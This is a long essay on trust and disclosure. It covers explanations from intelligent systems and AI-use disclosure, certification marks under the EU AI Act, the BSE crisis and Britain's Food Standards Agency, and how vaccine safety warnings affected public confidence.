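Malin Eiband and colleagues, in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (2019), gave 30 people a prototype that recommended meals. One group received no explanations, one received real ones and one received statements that looked like explanations but contained no information. The empty explanations produced about as much trust as the real ones. With about ten people in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference, so the result is a warning, but not proof, that explanations can gain trust without any content.

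Both experiments on explanations predate today's chatbots, so their effect sizes may no longer apply. Current models are far more accurate, so accepting their answers is more often right. They can also fluently justify a wrong answer, which may make their remaining errors harder to notice. A test of current models would need to include enough wrong answers to measure both effects.

Disclosing AI use can instead reduce trust in the person who discloses it. Schilke and Reimann (2025), in *The transparency dilemma*, found that people trusted someone less after learning that the person had used AI, apparently because the use seemed less legitimate. The University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* reports that the result was consistent across 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants. Trust fell even when the wording of the disclosure varied, and whether disclosure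 was compulsory or voluntary.

According to the University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less*, people who used AI lost more trust if someone else exposed it than if they disclosed it themselves. A person who discloses therefore accepts a certain but smaller loss to avoid a possible larger one, while a person who expects never to be found out does best by keeping quiet. This is adverse selection again, since people who disclose voluntarily may be more honest than those who don't, yet they lose trust for disclosing.

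*Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) examined how the amount of detail about AI use in news writing affected readers. Only some disclosures lowered trust, and the paper described a trade-off between readers' wish for transparency and their trust in the article. Neither result makes disclosure a mistake, since readers are right to trust an article less if an editor used AI carelessly. But a plain statement that "AI helped write this" doesn't distinguish careful use from careless use, so some of the loss of trust will be undeserved.

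The EU's AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark its output so that software can detect it. Systems on sale before August 2026 had until 2 December to comply. If people react to this disclosure as they did in the experiments, the rule could lower trust while giving the public accurate information.

### What makes a mark informative

The first requirement is that bad products fail the assessment. In the worked example, 60 of 100 AI services were reliable and the threshold for relying on one was 80%. If an assessor gives a mark to 95% of the reliable services, the value of the mark depends on how many unreliable services also receive it.

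| Unreliable services that get the mark | Chance that a marked service is reliable |
|---|---|
| 95% | 60% |
| 50% | 74% |
| 35% | 80% |
| 10% | 93% |
| 1% | 99% |

If the assessor passes 95% of both reliable and unreliable services, people learn nothing from the mark. The assessor has to reject almost two-thirds of the unreliable services before the marked ones are safe enough to rely on. For a tool that checks drug doses, where the threshold was 99%, it would have to reject more than 98%. A certifier that wants its mark taken seriously should therefore test some products it knows to be faulty and publish how many it catches.

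Failures also need to be visible. British food hygiene ratings show them by giving a bad restaurant a low score, whereas the absence of Canada's planned certificate could mean either a refusal or no application. Under the AI Act, a notified body that refuses to approve a system must inform other notified bodies, which makes it harder for a provider to try one assessor after another until one approves its system. The public does not receive this information. A provider that assesses its own system does not have to tell anyone else if the system fails.

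Finally, the assessor should lose something when it approves a bad product. TRUSTe earned a fee only when it issued a certificate, and its terms forbade users to rely on its certifications. Edelman suggests making certifiers liable for their worst mistakes and requiring them to publish complaints. Notified bodies in the EU already face more pressure than TRUSTe did, because they must normally carry liability insurance and a national authority can withdraw their approval. But providers can choose their notified body, so one known for strictness may lose customers.

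Strict assessment is also slow. BBBOnLine's careful checks produced a backlog, and it had issued only 631 privacy certificates when it closed the programme to new applicants. The EU faces the same difficulty with many more kinds of product, which is one argument for letting most providers assess themselves. Inspectors could examine a random sample of self-assessed systems and publish the failure rate and the names of those that failed. This would cost far less than assessing every system in advance and give buyers some idea of how reliable a self-awarded mark is.

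## Mad cow disease and the British Food Standards Agency

For years ministers told the public that British beef was safe while mad cow disease, a fatal brain disease, spread through the country's cattle. In 1996 they announced that it had probably passed to people. After this failure of official reassurance, Parliament created the Food Standards Agency (FSA). The FSA and local councils run Britain's food hygiene ratings, which are based on inspections that a restaurant can fail.

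### BSE from 1986 to 1996

Government vets identified the disease, bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), in November 1986. Farmers had been spreading it unknowingly through cattle feed that contained protein from the remains of other animals. The government banned such feed in July 1988 and asked a group of experts, led by the Oxford zoologist Richard Southwood, to assess the danger.

Southwood's group reported in February 1989 that BSE was most unlikely to affect human health. It reasoned largely from scrapie, a similar disease that sheep had carried for more than two centuries without any known harm to people. The group also warned that the consequences would be extremely serious if it was wrong. In the following years, officials and ministers often cited the conclusion without the warning, treating a provisional judgement as settled.

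In November 1989 the government banned from human food the parts of cattle most likely to carry the infection, including the brain and spinal cord. This offal ban went further than Southwood's group had recommended, and ministers presented it as extra caution about a risk they considered remote.

In May 1990 a cat died of a similar disease, which suggested that BSE could infect species that scrapie had not. Newspapers asked whether beef was safe. The agriculture minister, John Gummer, responded by offering his four-year-old daughter a burger in front of television cameras. The gesture is a clear case of reassurance because such diseases take years to produce symptoms, so it would have looked the same if the burger had been infectious.

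On 20 March 1996 the health secretary, Stephen Dorrell, told Parliament that doctors had found ten cases of a new form of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal human brain disease. The most likely explanation was that the patients had been exposed to BSE before the offal ban. The agriculture minister, Nick Brown, told the House of Commons that this variant, known as vCJD, had killed 86 people by February 2001 (Hansard, 2001). The British total eventually reached 178. By the time the official inquiry reported, more than 170,000 cattle had died of BSE or been destroyed, not counting the many more that the government slaughtered as a precaution.

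Domestic sales of beef products fell by about 40% almost immediately after the announcement, and within a week the European Union had banned exports of British beef. Yet people had trusted beef most in the late 1980s, before the offal ban, when it was probably much more dangerous than in 1996. Many stopped buying it after much of the risk had passed.

### Why ministers reassured the public

The BSE Inquiry, led by the judge Lord Phillips, published its *Findings and Conclusions* in October 2000. The report cleared the government of lying. It found that ministers and officials sincerely believed the risk to humans was remote, so they were "preoccupied with preventing an alarmist over-reaction". The inquiry called the resulting campaign of reassurance a mistake. The Los Angeles Times' *Britain Minimized 'Mad Cow' Illness, Report Says* used the report's own word for the policy, "sedation".

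The fear of over-reaction was reasonable. If BSE had been harmless to people, a panic would have ruined farmers for nothing and driven shoppers away from safe food, which is misplaced distrust. But the right response to a risk depends on how bad the harm would be as well as how likely it is. Southwood's group thought that the chance of harm was small but that the size of the harm, L in the earlier worked example, might be very large. Ministers mostly passed on the advice that the chance was small and left out how large the harm might be.

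This explains how honest people could mislead the public for years. An official who thinks a danger is remote and expects the public to exaggerate it will tend to leave out the caveats, and each statement will seem fair to the person making it. But a listener who hears only the conclusion can't tell whether it is a well-tested finding or a guess based on a disease in sheep, and has no reason to expect that it might change.

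The inquiry credited most of those who dealt with BSE before March 1996. It thought the government had acted sensibly in many respects, though its precautions were sometimes late and poorly enforced. It also found that officials had at times waited for outside scientists when the government could have decided faster on its own. People felt betrayed when the 1996 announcement came, and the inquiry concluded that confidence in official statements about risk had suffered. That judgement is plausible, but the inquiry's key conclusions include no figure for the loss of confidence, so its size is harder to establish than the fall in beef sales.

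### How reassurance weakened the offal ban

The offal ban protected people only if slaughterhouse workers cut out the whole spinal cord and inspectors checked that they had. In 1995, more than five years after the ban took effect, government vets began making unannounced visits to slaughterhouses and found pieces of spinal cord still attached to carcasses that inspectors had passed as fit to eat.

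The BSE Inquiry linked such lapses to the fact that, before 1996, many of those responsible did not think BSE threatened humans and so applied the rules less rigorously. The government had not told the public, or "those whose job it was to implement and enforce" the precautions, that there might be a risk. A meat inspector watching a fast production line had to choose what to check closely. If ministers were saying that beef was perfectly safe, the inspector would have seen little reason to stop the line for a few centimetres of spinal cord.

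Reassurance therefore misinformed consumers and also gave people less reason to enforce the ban, even though ministers could call beef safe partly because of that ban. The public could not tell that anything was wrong, because meat from a carcass with some spinal cord left in it looks and tastes normal.

Reassurance was probably not the only cause. The inquiry also criticised officials for not thinking hard enough about how a policy would work in practice, and some slaughterhouses would have cut corners whatever ministers said. No one can say how many deaths better enforcement would have prevented. Many of the victims were probably infected before the ban began in November 1989, and so before Gummer posed with the burger.

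### The remedy

The Food Standards Agency opened in April 2000, six months before the inquiry reported. The new Labour government had promised it in response to BSE and other food scares. The agency is a government department with no minister in charge, and it answers to Parliament through health ministers. Its board meets in public, and the Food Standards Act 1999 allows it to publish the advice it gives to ministers.

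Supporters of the new agency had argued that one ministry could not both promote farming and protect consumers. But the inquiry found that the agriculture ministry had not had a policy of favouring producers at consumers' expense in dealing with BSE, although the Los Angeles Times listed protecting beef exports among the government's motives. If the main fault was fear of alarming the public, moving the work to an independent agency would not fix it, because the agency's staff could have the same fear.

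Open meetings and published advice deal more directly with what went wrong. Officials find it harder to drop a scientist's warning when outsiders can compare the advice with what they say about it. But Southwood's report was public, and its warning still disappeared from official statements. Publication helps only if a journalist, an opposition politician or a rival expert reads the original and publicly objects to the difference.

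The agency's recent reports on itself are a good sign of openness. In September 2026 its board received *Local authority performance update* (Barnhouse, 2026), which covers how well councils enforce food law. In it, the agency admitted that it could not provide reliable figures for England and Northern Ireland on food standards, which cover what food contains and how companies label it. Nearly all the detailed returns that councils had sent through a new reporting system had failed its automatic checks. The paper includes an apology to the board. The agency therefore passes one of the tests proposed earlier for a regulator, which is whether it ever publishes findings that embarrass it or its funders.

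### Hygiene ratings

The agency launched the Food Hygiene Rating Scheme in 2010. Council officers visit restaurants, takeaways and food shops, usually without warning, and assess how staff handle food, the condition of the premises and how the business manages safety. They rate each business from 0 to 5. The agency publishes the rating online, and the business receives a sticker showing it for its window. Officers also place each business in a risk category that affects how often they should visit, from about every six months for category A, the highest risk, to intervals that can reach three years for category E, the lowest.

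Wales and Northern Ireland require businesses to display their rating sticker. Display is voluntary in England, so a café rated 1 can choose not to show its rating. This is less of a problem than adverse selection in voluntary labels, because every inspected business has a rating and customers can look up one that isn't displayed.

The Food Standards Agency's *Food and You 2* (2026), which surveyed 5,898 adults in the summer of 2025, found that 55% had checked a business's rating in the past year, up from between 41% and 44% in earlier rounds. Among those who had heard of the scheme, 52% said the lowest rating they would accept was 4, compared with 39% in the winter of 2020–21. These customers trust some kitchens and not others, as O'Neill recommends, based on evidence that a kitchen might not have been able to provide.

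The evidence that ratings improve hygiene is weaker. The share of businesses with the top rating rose from 72% in March 2020 to 78% in 2026, while the share rated 3 or higher stayed at 97% for five years. Businesses may have improved to win customers or for other reasons. The three nations' latest results also do not show a clear benefit from compulsory display.

| | Display of rating | Businesses rated 5 | Hygiene inspections overdue, April 2026 |
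|---|---|---|---|
| England | Voluntary | 77.8% | 30.6% |
| Wales | Compulsory | 75.2% | 39.2% |
| Northern Ireland | Compulsory | 83.3% | 20.8% |

Wales has required businesses to display their ratings since 2013 but has a smaller share of top ratings than England. That share might have been even smaller without the law. A fair test would compare each nation's trend before and after its law took effect and allow for differences in how strictly officers mark.

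Ratings seem to reflect the risk of illness. According to the BBC's *Delays in food hygiene inspections a 'serious public health issue'*, the agency's research found a higher risk from E. coli, salmonella, norovirus and listeria at premises rated 3 than at those rated 5. This gives customers a reason to prefer a 5, but it doesn't show whether publishing ratings makes fewer people ill overall.

The best-known study of that question concerns Los Angeles County, which introduced letter grades for restaurant windows in 1998. The economists Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie estimated in 2003 that the grades had cut hospital admissions for foodborne illness by 20%. In 2019 Daniel Ho and two colleagues found that this result did not hold with better data. A very large salmonella outbreak had struck southern California before the grades began, so admissions would have fallen anyway. Ho and his colleagues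 also found the same apparent benefit in nearby counties that had not changed their grading.

Despite this weak evidence, the agency wants to extend compulsory display. Antcliffe (2026), in *Future of Food Regulation report to the FSA Board*, proposed requiring it in English premises and online across the United Kingdom. Antcliffe also wants to stop businesses from re-registering to pass as new, which could let an owner replace a bad rating with none. Closing that loophole might matter as much as the sticker, since customers can avoid a failing kitchen only if its bad rating stays with it.

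### Trust scores and inspections

The agency treats public trust as a formal measure of its success. Its strategy is called "Food you can trust", and three of the four indicators for its first aim are survey questions about consumer confidence. In the 2025 survey, 94% of people were confident that the food they buy is safe. Of those who knew something about the agency, 79% trusted it to do its job.

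The table shows confidence figures from the longest-running survey question about the agency's own work alongside councils' inspection figures. The confidence figures come from the Food Standards Agency's *FSA Strategy* (2026), an annual progress report to the board, and the rest come from Barnhouse. The inspection figures are for April of each year, and the confidence figures are from the next survey.

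| | 2020 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident that the FSA protects the public from food risks | 84% | 78% | 83% | 83% | No survey yet |
| Hygiene inspections overdue | 14.7% | Not collected | 48.1% | 37.8% | 30.9% |
| Overdue at highest-risk businesses (A) | 1.0% | 0.5% | 1.3% | 1.4% | 1.8% |
| Overdue at lowest-risk businesses (E) | 26.8% | Not collected | 73.6% | 58.0% | 50.1% |
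| Businesses awaiting a first rating | 30,968 | 39,454 | 41,183 | 38,774 | 36,057 |

Confidence was almost the same in 2025 as in 2020, although the share of inspections overdue had more than doubled. Confidence dipped in 2023, when councils were still recovering from the pandemic, and rose again as they began to catch up. The agency's progress report gives no cause for the dip. It seems unlikely that the public was reacting to the backlog, since the agency itself did not collect the figures for lower-risk businesses in 2023.

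The number of inspections is harder to compare across years than the percentages. The published figures imply that England had about 5,600 inspections due at A-rated businesses in the year to April 2020 and about 1,200 in the year to April 2026. Kitchens are unlikely to have become that much safer. The agency switched from detailed annual returns to simpler surveys during the pandemic, and councils may now be counting different things. The figures also imply that councils completed about 269,000 hygiene inspections in 2019–20, 109,000 in 2023–24 and 125,000 in 2025–26. The recovery since 2024 is probably real, but the size of the earlier fall is doubtful.

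Councils in the three nations also had just under 14% fewer food hygiene posts in 2022–23 than in 2010–11, according to BigHospitality's *‘Substantial decline’ in food safety officers ‘putting unsustainable pressure on existing teams’* (2023), and about one post in seven was vacant in 2022. Staffing has since begun to recover, with the equivalent of 1,582 full-time officers in post in April 2026, up 5.7% in a year. The number of newly registered food businesses rose by 8.7% over the same year.

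In *Food*, a written answer to Parliament, the minister Dalton (2025) reported that England had 1,828 authorised hygiene officers at the end of 2024–25, 55% more than three years earlier. This figure can make the recovery look much stronger, but it counts people, many of whom spend only part of their time on food. The full-time equivalent was 1,288.

So trust stayed high while capacity fell, and has changed little as some of the capacity came back. People who trust that a meal out is usually safe are probably right. Councils have used their limited staff sensibly and still reach 98% of the highest-risk kitchens on time, and most of the missed visits are to places with a good record.

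But the same people would probably still believe it if inspections got worse. Ratings come from a business's last inspection, so they go out of date when visits are late. That makes the steady 97% weaker evidence than it looks. About 36,000 businesses, or 6%, have no hygiene rating at all, which Barnhouse calls a significant unknown risk to public health. In the latest returns, 47 English councils had taken no food samples for hygiene testing.

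The gap is widest for labels. Food standards inspections are supposed to catch fraud, wrong ingredients and missing allergen warnings. In April 2025, 81% of these inspections were overdue, up from 35% in 2020. That summer, 86% of people in the Ipsos survey were confident that food labels were accurate, up from between 81% and 83% in earlier rounds. Some of the overdue inspections may not have mattered much, since the agency was replacing the old timetable with one aimed at riskier businesses. Still, the rise in confidence can hardly be due to councils checking more labels.

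Small food businesses see inspectors more often than shoppers do, and their confidence, unlike that of shoppers, has fallen. The share that thought the agency was good at finding poor standards and acting on them fell from 90% in 2023 to 85% in 2025. They may be noticing the strain, but their views of the agency's communication and its understanding of small firms also worsened, which suggests a more general discontent.

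The measured level of trust in the Food Standards Agency depends on the survey. The agency's *Consumer Insights Tracker*, which uses a YouGov online panel, asks much the same question as its main survey about whether people trust the agency to do its job. Between April and June 2026, 60% to 64% of those who knew something about the agency said yes, compared with 79% in the main survey a year earlier. Much of that gap probably comes from how the two surveys find respondents. The gap is larger than any change in confidence in the agency since 2020, so an agency judged on its score would gain more from choosing the survey with the higher result than from anything it has done in that time.

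### Confidence as evidence of safety

In its 2026 progress report, the Food Standards Agency told its board that high public confidence supported the view that controls "continue to be effective and visible". It cited falling public concern about British food in the same way. By that reasoning, shoppers' lack of concern in 1994 would have been evidence that slaughterhouses were removing spinal cords.

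The same report contained better evidence of food safety than public confidence, and some of it was worse news. Infections with campylobacter and salmonella, two common causes of food poisoning, exceeded the agency's thresholds in 2024. Reported food and feed incidents rose by 13% in 2025–26, to 2,067. These findings don't prove that inspection has failed, because many infections begin on farms or in home kitchens, and more reports can mean better detection. But illness is much closer to what the agency exists to control than public confidence is. If confidence tracked safety, the two should move in opposite directions, and over this period they did not.

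The agency disclosed the bad results to a board that meets in public and began an investigation, which the agriculture ministry of the 1980s might not have done. The weakness is in how it uses the trust score. It asked the board whether to aim for higher public trust or maintain the present level, but did not ask whether trust might be too high for the amount of checking that supports it.

The agency has also stopped taking a measurement that could help to answer that question. As part of its surveillance, it used to have a standard basket of foods tested, but in 2024–25 it replaced this with sampling guided by intelligence about likely problems. Targeted sampling should catch more bad products for the same money, but it cannot show what share of ordinary food is bad, because inspectors choose samples they already suspect. The agency now has a regular estimate of how many people trust labels,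 but a poorer idea of how many labels are accurate.

The next reform may make the agency more dependent on what companies tell it. At the government's request, it is designing a national system for regulating large food businesses, starting with retailers. Under one of the two options that Antcliffe recommends, these businesses would send data and audit evidence directly to the agency, while councils would keep their legal role. Ten retailers have nearly 97% of the grocery market, so the agency could spot a problem in their records long before local inspectors noticed a pattern. Some council officials object that small businesses pose more risk. Company data would also need checking against evidence the company does not control, such as findings from unannounced visits like those that found the spinal cords in 1995.

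## Vaccine safety warnings and public confidence

British ministers played down BSE partly because they expected the public to over-react to bad news. Vaccine regulators have the same worry, but their job includes looking for safety problems and announcing them. Some of their announcements have come while researchers were running surveys, which provide evidence of what happens to trust when an authority admits a problem.

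### How regulators find rare side effects

A trial of 30,000 people will usually miss a side effect that affects one person in 100,000, so regulators keep checking a vaccine after they approve it. Doctors, patients and manufacturers send them reports of suspected harm. These reports arrive quickly but cannot show that the vaccine was the cause, because some people would have fallen ill anyway. Where researchers can link vaccination records to hospital records, they can compare how often vaccinated and unvaccinated people fall ill.

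Regulators judge whether reports of illness after vaccination are unusual by comparing the number of cases with the number they would expect without the vaccine. In March 2021 the German regulator had seven reports of clots in the veins that drain the brain, among 1.6 million people who had received AstraZeneca's Covid-19 vaccine. If about 16 people in a million normally have such a clot each year, about one case would be expected among 1.6 million people in any two weeks. The chance of seven or more occurring by coincidence would be less than one in 10,000.

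Comparing cases of an illness among vaccinated people with its rate in the general population can detect a risk only if the regulator counts the right illness. *The impact of pausing the Oxford-AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine on uptake in Europe* (Jain and Lorgelly, 2022) states that by 10 March the European Medicines Agency had received 30 reports of clots of all kinds among about 5 million recipients. The agency announced that this was no higher than the number seen in the general population. That was correct, but because ordinary clots are common, the total could not rule out a higher risk of one rare kind.

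If the evidence of harm looks serious, a regulator can add a warning, restrict the vaccine to certain age groups, pause its use or withdraw it. This is verification, because a vaccine can still fail a safety check after millions of people have had it.

### Vague and open messages about a vaccine

Petersen, Bor and colleagues (2021), in *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines*, tested how people react when they learn of a vaccine's drawbacks. More than 13,000 people, half Danes and half Americans, read about a hypothetical Covid-19 vaccine, because giving them misleading details about a real one would have been unethical.

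In *Public reactions to communication of uncertainty*, by Stedtnitz, Szewach and Johns, some participants read a vague, reassuring message, such as that the vaccine was "sufficiently effective" or had "acceptable" side effects. Others read specific facts, which could be neutral, favourable or unfavourable. An unfavourable message might disclose that the vaccine was less effective or less safe than a flu vaccine.

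Specific facts increased support for the vaccine when they were neutral or favourable. Unfavourable facts made people less willing to be vaccinated but increased their trust in the health authorities. Vague reassurance did not make people more willing either, and it lowered trust and increased belief in conspiracy theories. Stedtnitz and colleagues describe the unfavourable facts as "barely more damaging" to willingness than the vague message.

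An honest official with bad news can only disclose it or be vague about it, and in this experiment vagueness did little to raise uptake and reduced trust. Participants who were given unfavourable facts became less willing to be vaccinated, but this was at least partly warranted, since they had learned that the vaccine was worse. In Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects*, Petersen calls this hesitancy "reason-based" and argues that authorities can still explain why the vaccine is worth having.

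Petersen also claims there that openness "ensures long-term trust", but this goes further than the evidence, because the experiments measured trust and intentions without following anyone into a later vaccination campaign. The vague messages were also a weak form of reassurance. British ministers had said flatly that beef was safe, and a confident claim like that may persuade more people than talk of "acceptable" side effects, at least until events contradict it.

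### Balanced and persuasive messages

Kerr, Schneider and colleagues (2022), in *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence*, started from messages that British authorities had used. One, from the National Health Service website, called the Covid-19 vaccines "safe and effective" and urged people to get vaccinated. The researchers rewrote it to present vaccination as the reader's choice. They added trial results, the frequency of common side effects and what scientists did not yet know, and they corrected some likely misunderstandings. In April 2021, 1,959 unvaccinated British adults under 50 each read one of the two versions.

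In a second experiment, 1,034 people read either the government's arguments for a new nuclear power plant or a balanced version. Both groups then rated how trustworthy they found the message and its unnamed producers.

| Average rating, from 1 to 7 | Persuasive | Balanced |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine information | 5.28 | 5.39 |
| Producers of the vaccine information | 5.16 | 5.28 |
| Nuclear power information | 4.70 | 4.92 |
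| Producers of the nuclear power information | 4.35 | 4.63 |

The differences for vaccines could easily be due to chance. Those for nuclear power are statistically significant but small, at about a fifth of a standard deviation. In both experiments, people who already doubted the vaccine or nuclear power trusted the balanced message more than the persuasive one, while supporters mostly trusted both about equally. The 14% of participants in the vaccine experiment who most favoured the vaccines trusted the persuasive message slightly more. Most participants in that experiment already thought well of the vaccines, which may be why average trust differed so little between the two messages.

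In the vaccine experiment, readers of the two messages were equally willing to be vaccinated. But in the nuclear experiment, readers of the persuasive message supported the new plant more than readers of the balanced one, even though they trusted it less. Persuasion can therefore work on people who notice it and trust the source less as a result. A government that measured only support for the plant would have preferred the persuasive message without seeing that people trusted it less.

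Even the persuasive message in the vaccine experiment mentioned that serious side effects such as blood clots were extremely rare. The experiment therefore compared two fairly honest messages, and it cannot show what happens when an authority leaves out a known danger.

### Admitting uncertainty before bad news arrives

Officials who repeated Southwood's conclusion about BSE without its warning took the risk that the conclusion would prove wrong. Stedtnitz and colleagues tested the effects of a similar omission in December 2020 with 2,165 British adults. Everyone read an estimate of how safe or how effective a hypothetical vaccine was, and some also saw the range in which the true figure might lie. Seeing the range did not make people noticeably less willing to be vaccinated. All participants then learned that the vaccine had turned out worse than the estimate, though just inside the range.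 Those who had seen the range lost less confidence in the vaccine.

Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues (2022), in *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, found much the same with 328 British adults. When conflicting information followed a government announcement, trust and intention to be vaccinated fell more among people who had read a confident announcement than among those who had read one that acknowledged uncertainty. The difference in intention was about a third of a standard deviation, but with so few participants it could have been anywhere from an eighth to a half.

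In both experiments, the caveat helped because bad news followed. If the vaccine had performed as expected, the confident announcement would have done no harm.

Officials can mislead people by exaggerating doubt as well as by hiding it. The University of Copenhagen's *Uncertainty-based communication fuels vaccine scepticism* (2026) reports an experiment with nearly 3,000 Americans. Some read a web page that US health authorities had adopted in 2025, which stressed that a link between vaccines and autism could not be ruled out. Others read the earlier page, which plainly denied any link. Readers of the newer page thought vaccines riskier, were less willing to be vaccinated and trusted the authority less. Many studies have looked for such a link without finding one, so the newer page gave readers a less accurate idea of the evidence.

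### The blood clots of 2021

*Information and vaccine hesitancy* records that 17 EU countries had suspended AstraZeneca's vaccine by 16 March 2021. Two days later the European Medicines Agency concluded that the vaccine's benefits outweighed its risks, and most of those countries soon resumed using it. In April the agency listed blood clots with a low platelet count as a very rare side effect. Twelve of the 28 countries that Jain and Lorgelly studied then restricted the vaccine to older people, for whom Covid-19 was much more dangerous.

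The estimated risk rose as regulators learned what to look for. In mid-March the British regulator put it at less than one case per million people vaccinated. By the end of the month it had 79 reported cases, 19 of them fatal, from about 20 million doses, or roughly four per million. The figure later reached about 15 per million first doses. The regulator gave its early estimate honestly, but anyone who had presented it as settled would have had to retract it within weeks.

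US authorities paused Johnson & Johnson's vaccine on 13 April after six similar cases in nearly 7 million doses. They lifted the pause ten days later and added a warning. By then they had found about seven cases per million doses among women aged 18 to 49, and about one per million among older women.

According to *‘Erring on the side of rare events’?*, 55% of Germans and 61% of French people considered AstraZeneca's vaccine unsafe, and American confidence in Johnson & Johnson's fell from 52% to 37% after the pause. People mostly distinguished between vaccines, and confidence in vaccination in general suffered less. For *The impact of the AstraZeneca suspensions on the public’s vaccination intentions*, De Vries, Claassen and colleagues (2022) surveyed 2,628 Dutch people in two rounds, shortly before the suspension and just after it ended. Willingness to have a Covid-19 vaccine did not change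 significantly, but trust in the campaign fell by 0.2 on a five-point scale. Willingness to have AstraZeneca's vaccine was 0.7 points lower than willingness to have a Covid-19 vaccine in general.

Surveys taken before and after a suspension could miss a dip in between. Albanese, Fallucchi and Verheyden (2022), in *Can a supranational medicines agency restore trust after vaccine suspensions?*, used survey responses collected in Luxembourg and nearby regions throughout March. They estimate that willingness to be vaccinated was falling fast before the EMA's statement of 18 March, then jumped by almost 50 percentage points within hours. A jump that large is hard to believe. The main estimate rests on about 130 responses from people who chose to answer an online survey, and the true jump could have been anywhere from 21 to 83 points. The estimate also combines the effect of the statement with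 that of governments resuming vaccination the same evening. Still, an increase is plausible, because the agency had reviewed the evidence and could have decided against the vaccine.

Jain and Lorgelly compared vaccine uptake in 19 European countries that paused AstraZeneca's vaccine with uptake in nine that did not. By early May, the pause was associated with a fall of 0.5 percentage points in the share of adults who had received a first dose of any vaccine, which was not statistically significant. But the estimate is imprecise, and its published p-value implies that the pause could have had any effect from reducing uptake by around six points to increasing it by around five. The comparison could also miss a loss of confidence, because people in the nine countries heard about the blood clots too, and because vaccines were so scarce that spring that when one person turned down a dose, another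 could often take it.

Salmon, Schuh and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of vaccine pause due to Thrombosis with thrombocytopenia syndrome (TTS)*, surveyed Americans before, during and after the Johnson & Johnson pause. Among the unvaccinated, the share who were hesitant or opposed to vaccination rose by 0.7 percentage points a day before the pause and by 0.4 points a day during it, then levelled off. Willing people were leaving this group as they got vaccinated, so the rise does not by itself show growing hesitancy. People who were hesitant or opposed made up roughly 42% of all respondents before the pause, 43% during it and 40% afterwards.

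The researchers then described the safety problem to respondents and asked how it affected their views. The answers depended heavily on whether respondents trusted the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main US public health agency. The first two rows cover only unvaccinated people.

| Effect of the information about the pause | Trust the CDC | Do not trust the CDC |
|---|---|---|
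| More willing to have a different Covid-19 vaccine | 44% | 13% |
| Less willing to have a different Covid-19 vaccine | 22% | 64% |
| More trust in vaccine safety monitoring | 47% | 19% |
| Less trust in vaccine safety monitoring | 13% | 52% |

People who trusted the CDC more often saw the pause as evidence that the monitoring worked, while those who did not more often saw it as confirmation that the vaccines were dangerous. This seems to conflict with Kerr and colleagues' finding that doubters responded best to balanced messages. But Kerr and colleagues compared two ways of presenting information, while Salmon and colleagues could not compare the pause with silence. Doubters might have reacted even worse if the CDC had said nothing and they had learned of the clots from a newspaper.

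Many people also understood the news only vaguely. Two-thirds of respondents knew about the pause, but of those who named clots as the reason, only 12% mentioned that the clots mainly affected women. Hesitancy followed much the same trend among younger women as among everyone else. Many people also became warier of the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines, although the problem did not involve them. In a later survey of 1,845 people who had received Johnson & Johnson's vaccine after the pause, 17.5% said nobody had told them about the risk, even though the authorities had disclosed it nationally.

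### Dengvaxia in the Philippines

Dengue, a disease spread by mosquitoes, is often worse the second time a person catches it. Dengvaxia, a vaccine made by the French company Sanofi, protects many people who have already had dengue. In people who have never had dengue, the vaccine seems to act like a first infection, so their first real infection can be as severe as a second.

The Philippine government began giving the dengue vaccine Dengvaxia to schoolchildren in April 2016, aiming to reach about a million in the regions with the most dengue. Trial results published the year before had shown more hospital admissions among the youngest vaccinated children, and some dengue researchers had warned that the vaccine might endanger children who had never been infected. In November 2017 the manufacturer, Sanofi, announced that a new analysis confirmed the danger to these children, and the government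 suspended the programme.

By then more than 830,000 children had received at least one dose of Dengvaxia, according to *Estimating the proportion of vaccine-induced hospitalized dengue cases among Dengvaxia vaccinees*. An estimated 80% to 85% of them had already had dengue. The vaccine may have put the other 125,000 to 166,000 at greater risk. Parents could not tell which group their child was in because nobody had tested the children first.

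The vaccine probably still prevented more serious illness than it caused, though that is little comfort to the family of a child it made ill. The World Health Organization later estimated that, where 70% of people had already been infected, vaccination would prevent about 13 hospital admissions for each one it caused.

After the announcement, many Filipinos blamed the vaccine whenever a vaccinated child fell seriously ill or died of dengue. Some of those cases would have happened anyway, because Dengvaxia only partly protects even children who have already had dengue. Distinguishing them from cases caused by the vaccine requires comparing observed cases with expected cases. This comparison is hard to explain to grieving parents, and politicians can easily ignore it.

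In 2015 the Philippines was among the ten countries with the most confidence in vaccines, according to *Medical knowledge, political tension, and social relevance*. Surveys led by the anthropologist Heidi Larson found that the share of Filipinos who strongly agreed that vaccines are safe fell from 82% in 2015 to 21% in 2018, and the share who strongly agreed that they are important fell from 93% to 32%. The questions were about vaccines in general, so people had also lost confidence in vaccines that had not changed, such as those for measles and polio.

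Vaccination rates fell, and outbreaks of measles and polio followed. Measles killed more than 500 people in 2019, most of them young children. The Dengvaxia scare was not the only cause. *Misinformation, infighting, backlash, and an ‘endless’ recovery* describes the Philippines as a country of more than 7,000 islands with too few health workers and persistent problems in getting vaccines to people.

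If Sanofi had kept quiet to protect trust, more children whom the vaccine could harm would have been vaccinated. The mass campaign began before anyone had established who was at risk, and trust fell after the manufacturer disclosed the risk 19 months later. In Europe and the United States, the authorities themselves announced pauses within weeks of the first reports, and most worried people could eventually have another vaccine, whereas Filipino parents could not undo an injection their child had already had. The surveys cannot separate the effect of Sanofi's announcement from that of the harm, the delay and the political fight that followed.

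### The case for persuasion

Many public health officials see nothing wrong with trying to persuade people. They can point out that someone who refuses a good vaccine out of fear may die, or may infect someone else who dies.

Suppose an epidemic would kill one in 1,000 unvaccinated people in a country of 10 million adults. A vaccine prevents 90% of those deaths, but its side effect kills two in every million people vaccinated. If disclosing the side effect leads 3% of adults to refuse the vaccine, 300,000 people go unvaccinated, which causes about 270 additional deaths from the epidemic and prevents fewer than one from the side effect. On these figures, an official who counts only the deaths in this epidemic should not disclose the side effect.

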